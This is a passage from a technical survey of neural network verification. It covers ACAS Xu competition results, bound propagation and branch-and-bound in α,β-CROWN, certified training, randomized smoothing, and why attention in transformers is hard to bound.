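VNN-COMP uses the same networks and properties. It checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 in 2026, proving 139 and refuting 47.

The table compares Reluplex with PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, on the six properties that concern a single network. It matches the 2026 instances to the properties by their order.

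| Property | Result in 2026 | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | holds | 5.4 hours | 3.2 seconds |
| 6 | holds | 50 hours | 10.3 seconds |
| 7 | fails | no answer | 1.8 seconds |
| 8 | fails | 11 hours | 1.4 seconds |
| 9 | holds | 28 hours | 2.1 seconds |
| 10 | holds | 5.5 hours | 1.6 seconds |

PyRAT proved property 1 in one to three seconds per network, including the four networks on which Reluplex had failed to finish. The 2026 times exclude program startup, which takes about 7.5 seconds for PyRAT.

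Property 7 turned out to be false. Six tools found a counterexample in less than eight seconds, and α,β-CROWN took 0.37 seconds. Many current tools first search quickly for counterexamples, for example by running the network on samples, and attempt a proof only if they find none. When a property is false, this can make the search through cases unnecessary.

The two sets of results also disagree slightly on property 2. It failed on 35 of 36 networks in 2017, but in 2026 it failed on 34 of what appear to be the same 36, and all three leading tools proved it for the other two. Rounding errors could explain the disagreement, since Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic and Katz and colleagues warned that their checks for such errors did not guarantee soundness. A slight difference between the two specifications could also explain it.

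### Where the speed came from

Measuring exactly how much of the improvement came from hardware and how much from methods would require running Reluplex on the competition's machines. The results still allow rough estimates because the 2026 tools differ in both.

These proofs do not require a graphics processor. The verifier nnenum ran without one, on a machine with 64 virtual processors, and proved all 139 properties that hold, though it found only 44 of the 47 counterexamples and received one penalty. It proved property 6 in 36 seconds. If Reluplex used a single processor in 2017, spreading its 50 hours perfectly over 64 would still take 47 minutes, almost 80 times as long as nnenum took. Individual processors did not become anywhere near 80 times faster in nine years, so most of the remaining speedup is probably due to better algorithms.

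A graphics processor may still help with the harder instances. For one network, nnenum needed 78 seconds to prove property 1, while PyRAT needed 2 seconds on a machine with a graphics processor. But the tools use different methods, and nnenum was faster on many easy instances. PyRAT's team had chosen a machine without a graphics processor a year earlier, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

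The network has only five inputs, so instead of splitting on ReLUs, a verifier can cut the box of allowed inputs into smaller boxes and compute bounds for each. In a smaller box, the bounds are tighter and more ReLUs are stable. Cutting each input's range into four pieces gives 1,024 boxes, which is manageable, whereas halving every pixel's range in a 784-pixel picture of a digit gives 2^784. The verifier can choose which boxes to cut further, and a graphics processor can handle many boxes at once because they do not depend on each other.

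PyRAT splits inputs for smaller networks and ReLUs for larger ones. CORA, which solved 184 of the 186 instances, splits both inputs and neurons. α,β-CROWN can split either. Kaulen and colleagues describe a 2025 addition to α,β-CROWN that discards the parts of a box that cannot contain a counterexample. In one application to control systems, this cut the total running time by more than half.

Two of the weaker entries in 2026 suggest that input splitting helps more on these networks than good bounds do. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, computes good linear bounds but never splits, and it proved 54 of the 139 true properties. Agate splits the inputs but computes only crude bounds, using interval arithmetic, and it proved 85.

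The networks stayed the same size over these nine years, each with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. The drop in verification time from days to seconds therefore measures progress on a problem of fixed size and does not show that verifiers can handle networks thousands of times larger. The gains from input splitting in particular depend on having few inputs.

### Two networks, or two runs of one

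Each of the ten properties restricts what one network may output on a single run. Other useful properties relate two runs. Monotonicity in an input, for example, means that raising that input never lowers the output, so it takes two runs to show a violation. Still others relate two networks, such as the requirement that a compressed network behave like the original.

Verifiers can handle both by combining two copies of a network, or two different networks, into one. Katz and colleagues did this in 2017 to check a property they called global robustness, which requires that for any two inputs at most δ apart, each output differs by at most ε. Unlike local robustness, this covers every input. But two copies of an ACAS Xu network have 600 ReLUs and, if the copies can receive different inputs, ten inputs instead of five. Halving each input range then gives 1,024 boxes instead of 32. Katz and colleagues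 could prove global robustness only for small networks.

The competition's first specification language could not express such properties directly. Daggitt (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, gives a formal definition of its more expressive successor, which allows several networks in one specification. VNN-COMP 2026 included two new ACAS Xu benchmarks in this language, with 50 instances each and about 100 seconds per instance. "Isomorphic" relates two networks of the same structure, and "monotonic" relates two runs of one network. (The organizers had not yet received full descriptions of either when they wrote their report.) Only a few of the 13 tools settled any of these instances:

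| Tool | Isomorphic: proved | Isomorphic: refuted | Monotonic: refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 47 |
| NNV | – | – | 50 |

All 50 monotonic properties are false, so that benchmark tests only how well tools find counterexamples. The isomorphic benchmark requires proofs. The three tools had tied on the original instances, but on this benchmark α,β-CROWN settled all 50, PyRAT 40 and Vibecheck 38.

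## Image classifiers: how the search is cut down, and when it still runs out of time

Splitting the input ranges works well for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, but a 32 × 32 pixel color image has 3,072 inputs. Verifiers for image classifiers therefore split mainly on ReLUs, and they prove as much as they can from each set of bounds to reduce the number of splits.

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, was developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Ladner and colleagues report that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, more than any other tool. α and β are two sets of numbers that it tunes while computing bounds.

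### Lines instead of intervals

Suppose the input a of an unstable ReLU lies between l, which is negative, and u, which is positive. Two straight lines enclose the ReLU on this range:

- Above: u(a − l)/(u − l), the line that joins the two ends of the graph.
- Below: αa, for any slope α between 0 and 1.

In the example f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), both ReLUs have inputs between −1 and 1. The upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for the first and (1 − x)/2 for the second. Their sum is 1 because x cancels, so f(x) ≤ 1, which proves f(x) ≤ 1.5 without any split. Interval arithmetic only gave an upper bound of 2. For the network g, which adds up n copies of f, the same lines give an upper bound of n, which is the true maximum. For n = 20, proving this bound takes one calculation with lines, compared with about a million cases with intervals.

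The slopes of the lower lines affect how tight the lower bound on f is. The first ReLU is at least α₁x and the second is at least −α₂x, so f(x) is at least (α₁ − α₂)x, which has a minimum of −|α₁ − α₂| on the input set. Slopes of 1 and 0 therefore give a lower bound of −1, while equal slopes give 0, the true minimum of f. α,β-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing all of them slightly in the direction that raises the lower bound, much as training adjusts weights. The tool can stop tuning at any point because any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, rounding errors aside.

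In a network with many layers, the calculation runs backward from the output. To show that a picture of a 7 cannot become a 1, the verifier looks for a positive lower bound on the score for 7 minus the score for 1:

1. It writes this difference as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. It replaces each unstable ReLU with a line, using the lower line if the ReLU's weight in the sum is positive and the upper line if it is negative. A stable ReLU equals either its input or 0, so replacing it loses nothing.
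3. It substitutes the formula for each ReLU's input, which turns the expression into a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until only pixels remain.
4. It sets each pixel to the end of its range that makes the result smallest.

This method substitutes numbers only in the last step, after adding up each pixel's contributions through different neurons. Some of these contributions cancel, as x did above. Interval arithmetic substitutes numbers at the first layer, so it loses these cancellations.

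The verifier needs l and u for every ReLU to draw the lines, so it must first bound the hidden neurons layer by layer, with a separate backward calculation for each neuron. α,β-CROWN can tune the slopes for these hidden bounds together with the slopes for the final bound.

### Making each split count

When the bounds fail to prove a property and the verifier splits on a ReLU, each case adds a constraint, such as "this ReLU's input is at least 0". The backward calculation can't use this constraint, because step 4 can handle only a separate range for each pixel.

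α,β-CROWN adds the constraint through a multiplier β. Take two inputs between −1 and 1, and suppose the backward calculation has given an output y the upper bound

y ≤ 1 − x₁ − x₂

This can be as high as 3, when both inputs are −1. Now suppose the current case requires a ReLU with input x₁ + x₂ to be active. Both inputs being −1 would violate this. Within the case, x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, so adding β(x₁ + x₂) for any β ≥ 0 can only raise the right-hand side, and the bound stays valid:

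y ≤ 1 − (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂)

With β = 0 the bound is still 3, with β = ½ it is 2, and with β = 1 it is 1. The tool tunes both β and the slopes by gradient steps. Again, every allowed value of β gives a valid bound.

This design also suits graphics processors. All cases share the network's weights and differ only in their bounds, slopes and multipliers, so the processor can handle thousands of them in one batch of matrix multiplications. Reluplex, by contrast, performed about three splits per second.

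Cutting planes carry information from one case to another. Suppose the search has closed the case in which neuron 3 is active and neuron 7 is inactive, so no counterexample can have this combination. If z₃ and z₇ are 1 for active and 0 for inactive, the inequality z₃ − z₇ ≤ 0 excludes the combination and allows the other three. Adding it to the remaining cases tightens their bounds, so the search closes some of them earlier.

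Making neurons stable before splitting on them can reduce the number of cases to check. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes the recent addition to α,β-CROWN that discards parts of the input set. It notes that a case with U unstable ReLUs can require 2^U further cases, so stabilizing one ReLU halves the worst case and stabilizing ten divides it by 1,024. As the method shrinks the input set, it also recomputes the bounds of hidden neurons, some of which become stable without any split.

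The order of the splits matters too, and there is no agreed best rule for it. Most tools use the current bounds to estimate which split would help most, and *Learning to Split* uses reinforcement learning to make this choice.

### The limit of bounding one neuron at a time

Lines work perfectly for f, but a small change to the formula defeats them:

k(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x

The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is 0 for every x. To bound it from above for x between −1 and 1, a verifier replaces the first ReLU with its upper line, (x + 1)/2, and the second, which is subtracted, with a lower line, αx. This gives ½ + (½ − α)x. The best slope is α = ½, which gives an upper bound of ½. No choice of lines does better, because a relaxation that treats the two ReLUs separately allows the first to output ½ and the second 0 when x = 0.

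One split at x = 0 settles a single copy, but proving that the sum of n copies, each with its own input, is at most n/4 takes about 2^(n/2) cases. The bound on the sum starts at n/2 and each split lowers it by ½, so every branch needs at least n/2 splits. The number of cases therefore grows as fast as it did with intervals for g.

It was unclear how much this matters for real classifiers until Salman and colleagues (2019) measured it in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They computed the best bounds that any relaxation of this kind can give, which took more than 22 years of processor time. On networks for handwritten digits and small color pictures, these bounds were not much better than those of existing fast methods. They still left a large gap between the perturbations they could prove harmless and those that attacks could exploit, so better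 lines alone would not have helped much.

Later methods get past this barrier in several ways. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja et al., 2020) still relaxes one ReLU at a time but considers all the values that feed into it, not just their sum, and obtains much tighter bounds. Other methods relax several neurons jointly. For k, adding the fact that ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x is enough. Cutting planes and splits also go beyond single neurons, and α,β-CROWN relies on both.

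Networks that exploit the weakness on purpose still cause trouble. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built instances whose robustness follows from a short mathematical argument. One family arranges ReLUs in pairs. Every ReLU is unstable on its own, but for any allowed input at least one in each pair is active, and this keeps the score for the right class positive. With 600 seconds per instance on a machine with 32 processor cores, five verifiers got very different results on 14 such instances:

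| Verifier | Proved, of 14 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 14 | 21 seconds |
| α,β-CROWN | 13 | 70 seconds |
| NeuralSAT | 6 | 510 seconds |
| Marabou | 2 | 508 seconds |
| nnenum | 0 | – |

The machine had no graphics processor, which probably put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage. PyRAT uses zonotopes, shapes that may capture the link within each pair because they let several neurons share the same source of error. A person who knows how the instances were built can prove all 14 on paper.

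### More unstable neurons, same function

A larger network usually has more unstable neurons, more layers and a different function, so comparing large and small networks does not show which of these makes verification slow. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) separates these factors with ReluSplitter, which uses the same identity that makes k hard, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t.

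In their example, x₁ lies between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. A neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1). Its input lies between 3 and 7, so it is always active. ReluSplitter picks a number inside that range, here 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three:

- p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3.5)
- q = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 3.5)
- output = ReLU(p − q + 4.5)

Since p − q equals x₁ + x₂ − 3.5, the output is the same as before. But p and q are both unstable. The network in the example had two unstable neurons and now has four, so the number of possible patterns rises from 4 to 16. (Only half of these can really occur, since p and q are never active together, but a verifier that bounds them separately does not use this fact.)

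To separate the effect of instability from that of size, Li and Nguyen also made a control version of each network with the same number of extra neurons but no added instability. They started from instances that the verifiers could solve within one or two minutes. The table gives the average increase in running time over the original network. MNIST_FC contains fully connected networks for handwritten digits, and the last two benchmarks are convolutional networks for small color pictures. NeuralSAT comes from Nguyen's own group.

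| Benchmark | Verifier | Control | ReluSplitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | −7% | −2% |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | +25% | +184% |
| MNIST_FC | α,β-CROWN | +7% | +1,161% |
| MNIST_FC | NeuralSAT | +11% | +539% |
| Oval21 | α,β-CROWN | +12% | +199% |
| Oval21 | NeuralSAT | +11% | +883% |
| SRI ResNet | α,β-CROWN | +305% | +623% |
| SRI ResNet | NeuralSAT | +7% | +394% |

In most rows, extra neurons add little verification time unless they are unstable. The exception is α,β-CROWN on SRI ResNet. It timed out on some control networks, even though it quickly solved both the original and the destabilized versions. Li and Nguyen have no explanation for this.

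A few extreme instances dominate the averages. For α,β-CROWN on MNIST_FC, the median increase in running time was only 10%, while one instance took about 150 times as long. Many of the original instances were so easy that the tool spent most of its time starting up. Unstable neurons don't slow the tool down if the first set of bounds proves the property, but once a search begins, they can make it take too long to finish. Li and Nguyen extended the time limit to 20 minutes for 55 destabilized instances from Oval21 and SRI ResNet that had timed out, and only seven became solvable.

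α,β-CROWN didn't slow down on ACAS Xu, probably because it can split the five inputs there instead of the ReLUs. Troxell and colleagues found a similar pattern across a broader set of instances. They estimated how many input directions the classifier's margin really depends on, by dividing the square of the sum of the gradient's absolute entries by the sum of their squares. The result is 1 if a single pixel matters and r if r pixels matter equally. When this number was small, the share of unstable neurons had little effect on how often verifiers timed out. On Oval21, the seven consecutive instances that at most two of the five verifiers could prove all had values above 1,000.

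Their results also show that the number of unstable neurons is not enough to predict slow verification. In the MNIST_FC benchmark, the last 16 instances stood out for their loose interval bounds, with a gap between bound and estimated margin at least 200,000 times the margin. Verification is slow when loose bounds force a search involving many unstable neurons and many relevant inputs.

The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark no longer challenges the best tools. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 120 instances, proving 96 and finding counterexamples for 24. SuperSimple, which never splits, found the same 24 counterexamples but proved only 28 of the other 96 instances.

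### Training a network to be verifiable

Developers can also make a network easier to verify through certified training, which includes the bounds in the training objective. For each training picture, an interval pass computes a lower bound on the right class's score and an upper bound on each wrong class's score within the perturbation radius. The loss is computed from these bounds, so training favors weights that keep the intervals narrow. This also makes many ReLUs stable.

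The price is accuracy. Intervals overestimate what a perturbation can do, so training with them penalizes some networks that are in fact robust, and the network has to give up useful features to keep its intervals narrow. A method called MTL-IBP softens this by mixing two losses:

loss = (1 − w) · (loss on an attacked picture) + w · (loss from intervals)

The attacked picture contains the most harmful perturbation that a quick search can find. With w = 1, the method trains on intervals alone. With a small w, the network is more accurate, but intervals can no longer prove its robustness, so the proof requires a verifier that uses branch and bound.

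Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Ladner and colleagues report the results. CIFAR-10 consists of small color pictures in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. "Wide" networks have as many layers as the others but more neurons in each. The last column gives the highest possible certified accuracy, which counts every picture that timed out as robust.

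| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
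| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, that is about 830 machine-hours, or five weeks, without an answer.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, widening the network more than doubled the timeouts. It also raised accuracy but lowered certified accuracy by almost six percentage points. We can't tell from these results whether the wide network is less robust, because its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, and the standard network's anywhere from 66.04% to 72.62%. Finding out would require more computing or a better verifier.

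At radius 8/255, widening made no difference to the timeouts. A likely reason is that training for a larger radius has to rely more on the interval loss, which leaves fewer unstable neurons in either network. These networks are easy to verify, but they misclassify about 43% of the pictures even without perturbation. Ordinary networks can classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 correctly, although they have different architectures and almost no certified robustness at this radius.

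Kaulen chose 60 instances from these models for a competition benchmark, based on how long α,β-CROWN had taken on each. α,β-CROWN had timed out on 18 of them. The table shows the best result on this benchmark and on two others, whose networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters.

| Benchmark, 2026 | Best tool | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training | α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 of 60 (63.3%) |
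| CIFAR-100 | α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 160 of 200 (80.0%) |
| TinyImageNet | Vibecheck | 139 | 39 | 178 of 200 (89.0%) |

α,β-CROWN came within one instance of Vibecheck on TinyImageNet. None of these percentages is a certified accuracy. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the proposers first removed the pictures that a single pass with linear bounds could prove, so the rates describe only what was left. The certified-training benchmark deliberately contains many hard instances, and its six-hour budget allows an average of six minutes each, compared with nearly 17 in the original study.

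How much the search contributes depends on the task. SuperSimple proved nothing on any of these three benchmarks. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, this is largely because of how the proposers selected the pictures. That explanation does not hold for the certified-training benchmark, where α,β-CROWN solved 12 of the 60 instances within ten seconds. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved, so a search added almost nothing.

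### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the search altogether by changing the classifier and accepting a small chance of error. The smoothed classifier runs the network on many copies of the picture, each with normally distributed random noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel, and returns the most common answer.

Suppose the network answers "cat" on a noisy copy with probability p. Changing the picture by a Euclidean distance r (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far p can fall. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the new probability is at least

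Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This stays above ½, so "cat" remains the most common answer, as long as r is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). The proof makes no assumption about the network's size or architecture.

Sampling gives a lower bound on p, whose exact value is unknown. Suppose the classifier labels all 10,000 noisy copies "cat". If p were 0.9993 or less, the chance of this would be at most 0.9993^10,000, or about 0.0009, so p is above 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9993) is about 3.19, the certified radius for σ = 0.25 is 0.25 × 3.19, or about 0.80.

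The radius grows slowly with the number of samples. If all copies agree, 1,000 of them give a radius of 0.62 and 100,000 give 0.95. Disagreement has a larger effect. If the classifier puts 1,000 of 100,000 copies in other classes, Hoeffding's inequality gives p > 0.984 and a radius of about 0.54.

These radii are Euclidean, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table of certified training, which limit the change to each input separately. Changing every input of a 3,072-input picture by ε moves it a Euclidean distance of ε√3072, or about 55ε. A radius of 0.80 therefore covers all changes of up to 3.7/255 per input. With 150,528 inputs, a common size for photographs, the same radius covers changes of only up to about 0.5/255 per input.

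The method runs the network 10,000 times, regardless of how many neurons are unstable. This allowed Cohen and colleagues to certify a full-size classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its certified accuracy was 49% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5.

The guarantee is weaker than a proof. It covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so each prediction requires running the network on many noisy copies of the picture, and the result is still an estimate. The guarantee can also be wrong. At 99.9% confidence, certifying 10,000 pictures could produce about ten false certificates. Developers usually have to train the network on noisy pictures, or it will classify the copies badly. More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. If the method fails to certify a picture, it produces no counterexample, so the developer does not learn whether a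 harmful perturbation exists.

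## A 138-million-parameter classifier and two small transformers: why parameter count misleads

Randomized smoothing can certify a full-size ImageNet classifier because it runs the network without analyzing its layers. Verifiers that do analyze the layers have also handled one, VGG-16, a convolutional network for photographs. It has 138 million parameters, the most of any network in VNN-COMP 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The same tool proved 123 of 200 properties on two vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, roughly 2,000 times fewer than VGG-16.

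The table adds two other benchmarks from the same competition, with α,β-CROWN's results on all four.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

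### Not a like-for-like comparison

The VGG-16 and transformer results do not show that transformers are harder to verify, because the instances differ in too many ways. VGG-16 has 150,528 inputs, but its specifications let anywhere from one pixel to every pixel change. Every transformer instance varies all 3,072 values of a small color image by up to 1/255 each.

The transformer benchmark also excludes easy cases. It leaves out every picture that a quick pass with linear bounds could prove and every picture for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, then keeps a random 100 of the remaining pictures per network. The success rate of 123 out of 200 therefore applies only to these harder pictures. Another tool, ACT, reportedly proved all 200. The time limit was 100 seconds for each transformer instance but averaged 20 minutes for VGG-16. With a limit of 100 seconds, α,β-CROWN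 would have solved 15 of the 18 VGG-16 instances.

The VGG-16 running times are more informative because all 18 instances use the same network. α,β-CROWN took 9 to 26 seconds on each of the first 15 and 1,051 to 1,103 seconds on each of the last three, so the time rose by a factor of up to 120 with no change in the parameters. The last three probably vary the most pixels. Vibecheck proved only one of those three, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved none.

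### Where the parameters of VGG-16 are

About 103 million of the 138 million parameters belong to a single matrix, which connects the 25,088 outputs of the convolutional part to a layer of 4,096 neurons. Multiplying by a fixed matrix is linear, so linear bounds pass through it without losing precision. The matrix takes memory and time to process, but it adds no cases for the verifier to search.

The cases come from the ReLUs, and VGG-16 has about 13.6 million of them. Suppose that only one pixel can change. Each neuron in the first layer takes its input from a square of 3 × 3 pixels, so the change reaches at most nine positions in each of that layer's 64 channels, or 576 neurons out of 3.2 million. The others receive a fixed input, so they are stable. The affected area grows with each layer, but across the whole network at most about 420,000 ReLUs, or 3% of the total, have an input that can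 change. Many of those will be stable too, because a faint change rarely pushes an input across 0.

If all the pixels can change, every ReLU can be affected, and this argument no longer helps.

### Image generators and traffic signs

The image generators show how much a small number of inputs can help verification. Each network combines a generator, which draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead at a requested distance, and a discriminator, which estimates the distance from the drawing. The five inputs are the requested distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance for all inputs in a small range.

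The largest of these networks has 68 million parameters, and some contain a vision transformer. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled 20 of the 21 instances. Even with only five inputs, the proofs were hard for some tools. NeuralSAT proved four of the eight properties that hold, and CORA and NNV proved none. A proof shows only that the discriminator's distance estimate agrees with the distance requested from the generator. If both networks make the same mistake, the generated image could still show the vehicle at another distance.

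No tool proved any property on the traffic-sign benchmark. Its three networks are binarized, with weights or neuron outputs restricted to −1 and 1, so they take little computation to run on small devices. One reason no tool succeeded is that most of the properties are false. α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of the 45, so at most nine could have been proved. The radii run from 1 to 15, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, and the order of the instances suggests that eight of the nine unsolved ones have the smallest radius.

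Binarized networks are also hard to bound because their neurons output the sign of their input, which jumps from −1 to 1 at 0. If the input range includes both negative and positive values, both outputs remain possible, however narrow the range is. A ReLU with a narrow input range around 0 outputs a number close to 0.

### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer represents its input as a list of vectors called tokens. In a language model a token stands for a word or part of a word, and in a vision transformer it stands for a square patch of the picture. Attention lets the tokens exchange information. Each attention head does this in four steps:

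1. It multiplies every token by fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value, which are all vectors.
2. It computes a score for each pair of tokens, by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other entry by entry and adding up the products. It then divides by a constant.
3. It applies softmax, which turns a token's scores s₁, …, sₙ into weights. Weight j is e^sⱼ divided by e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.
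4. It outputs the average of the values, using these weights.

Step 1 is linear and loses no precision. Steps 2 and 4 multiply two numbers that both depend on the input, whereas in an ordinary ReLU network one factor is always a fixed weight.

Take a single product qk, with q and k both between −1 and 1. Since 1 + q and 1 − k cannot be negative, neither can (1 + q)(1 − k), and multiplying this out gives an upper bound. Exchanging q and k gives another:

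- qk ≤ 1 + q − k
- qk ≤ 1 − q + k

At q = k = 0 the product is 0, but both bounds give 1. Halving both ranges reduces this gap to a quarter. More splitting narrows the gap further but never closes it, because a product stays curved on every piece, whereas a ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split at 0. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, each attention score is the sum of 64 such products.

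Softmax causes a further loss of precision if the verifier does not enforce that the weights add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights that lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to be equal, so they do not prove that the first token gets the most attention. But the three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token's weight is the largest by 0.2.

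Most transformers also use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Take the vector (x, −x) for x between 0.5 and 1.5. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is x, so the result is always (1, −1), apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A verifier that bounds the numerator and the denominator separately gets a range from ⅓ to 3 for the first entry. Zhang and colleagues limit such errors by using the fact that the squares of the d normalized entries add up to at most d, so no entry can exceed √(d − 1) in size. For d = 2, this gives the correct maximum of 1. For GPT-2 small, where d is 768, it gives 27.7, which is loose but does not grow with depth.

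The transformers in the competition avoid this last difficulty. Their designers replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, which uses a mean and a standard deviation fixed during training and is therefore linear once training ends. They also kept the networks shallow:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patches per picture | 4 | 16 |
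| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 59.78% | 62.21% |

An accuracy of about 60% is poor for this dataset, so the benchmark tests whether verifiers can handle attention at all but offers little evidence about verifying transformers that anyone would deploy.

### One head is already NP-hard

In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) shows that transformers are hard to verify even without their ReLU layers. Finding the largest output of a single attention head is NP-hard with only two tokens, if both can vary within boxes and one of them supplies the query.

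Softmax is not to blame. If the scores themselves vary independently within known ranges and the values are fixed, sorting the values is enough to find the worst case exactly. The difficulty lies in the score, which for two varying tokens u and v has the form

s = the sum of Mᵢⱼ · uᵢ · vⱼ over all i and j

If u is fixed, s is linear in v, so each entry of v can be set independently to the better end of its range. If both vary, the best choice for each entry of u depends on v, and vice versa. When all entries lie between −1 and 1, the maximum occurs at a combination of −1s and 1s. Ataei shows how to choose M so that finding this combination solves the well-known NP-hard problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

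Approximation is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always bound the head's output to within 1/200 of its range, even if the score varies by no more than 2. That much variation is ordinary for attention, since raising a token's score by 1 multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 2.7.

Robustness to word substitutions is easier to verify. If each of 20 words has ten allowed replacements, there are 10^20 possible sentences, but Ataei's method finds the exact worst case for one attention head from about 2,000 scores. The method requires the tokens to vary independently. After one layer of attention, every token depends on the others, so the method does not extend directly to deeper networks.

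### Tighter bounds for transformers in 2026

Several papers from 2026 improve the bounds on products. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from the two upper bounds above. An earlier method always used the same one, which can make the final bound much too loose. Suppose the calculation needs an upper bound on qk − q + k. Using qk ≤ 1 + q − k gives 1, the true maximum, while qk ≤ 1 − q + k gives 5. For qk + q − k, the first bound gives 5 and the second gives 1.

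Liu and colleagues use a ReLU to combine the two bounds. The smaller of two numbers A and B is A − ReLU(A − B), and replacing this ReLU with a lower line of slope α gives

(1 − α)A + αB

This is a valid upper bound for any α between 0 and 1, and it includes both original bounds as special cases. The verifier can tune α just as α,β-CROWN tunes its slopes. Liu and colleagues tested this on ten models that classify text as positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a compressed language model. For most of the 1,400 tasks, their bounds were tighter than those of the earlier method but took longer to compute.

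*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also blends existing linear bounds, and proposes a second family derived from tangents to quadratic bounds. Both families outperformed a bound that is optimal by one measure of average gap, and made it possible to verify many instances that existing methods could not. Their advantage grew with network depth. This fits the example of qk − q + k, because a bound with a small average gap can still be the wrong one for the calculation that follows.

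Ataei bounds a whole attention head at once. The method treats products such as qk as additional variables and adds constraints that link them to q and k, so the bound cannot combine the best attention pattern with values that no single input produces. The bound's error shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, it was tighter than linear bounds, typically by a factor of four to 20. A simpler version, which ignores the link between attention and values, handled a million tokens in 1.4 seconds once the ranges of the scores were known. Both results apply to one head at a time and to small changes in its input vectors.

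Zhang and colleagues work at a larger scale but mostly verify a different kind of property, namely whether an attention head still attends most to the same token when the input vectors change slightly. Their method expresses every quantity as a polynomial in shared variables between −1 and 1, which makes products exact. But multiplying two polynomials multiplies the number of terms, so the method has to merge small terms as it goes.

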